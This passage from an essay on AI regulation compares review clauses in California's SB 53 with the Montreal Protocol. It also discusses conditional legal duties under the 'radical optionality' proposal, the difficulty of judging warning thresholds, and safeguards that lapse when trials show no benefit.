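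The second is a review clause. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must consider each year whether SB 53's definitions need updating, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave reviews more force. It required a scientific assessment at least every four years and allowed members to tighten limits on chemicals already covered without each country ratifying the change. The original treaty would have halved the use of the main chemicals, but within three years, as the evidence grew stronger, its members agreed to eliminate them.

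The third is a duty that begins only when someone makes a finding specified in the law. *Import AI 456* (Clark, 2026) summarises "radical optionality", a proposal from the Institute for Law & AI that includes such conditional rules. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now, but build the expertise, information channels and legal powers they might need in a crisis. People who disagree about whether a danger is coming can still agree on what to do if it does. The legislature also passes the law before the evidence arrives. If verifying a finding takes one month and passing a law takes twelve, a conditional duty makes the response eleven months faster.

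Deciding whether the condition holds is difficult, as Anthropic and METR's disagreement over a warning threshold showed. A law would therefore have to specify who decides and what happens when the result is unclear. It could treat an unclear result as a reason to slow down, as OpenAI did with its Astra model.

Jack Clark, who supports the proposal, doubts its claim that powers to gather information are hard to abuse, because a determined government can turn a modest power into a much more forceful one. Conditions can limit that risk if they loosen rules as well as tighten them. A law could make a safeguard lapse when a trial of a stated size shows no benefit, unless the legislature votes to keep it. California could apply this to the three-hour reminder by letting operators test different intervals under an independent researcher's supervision.
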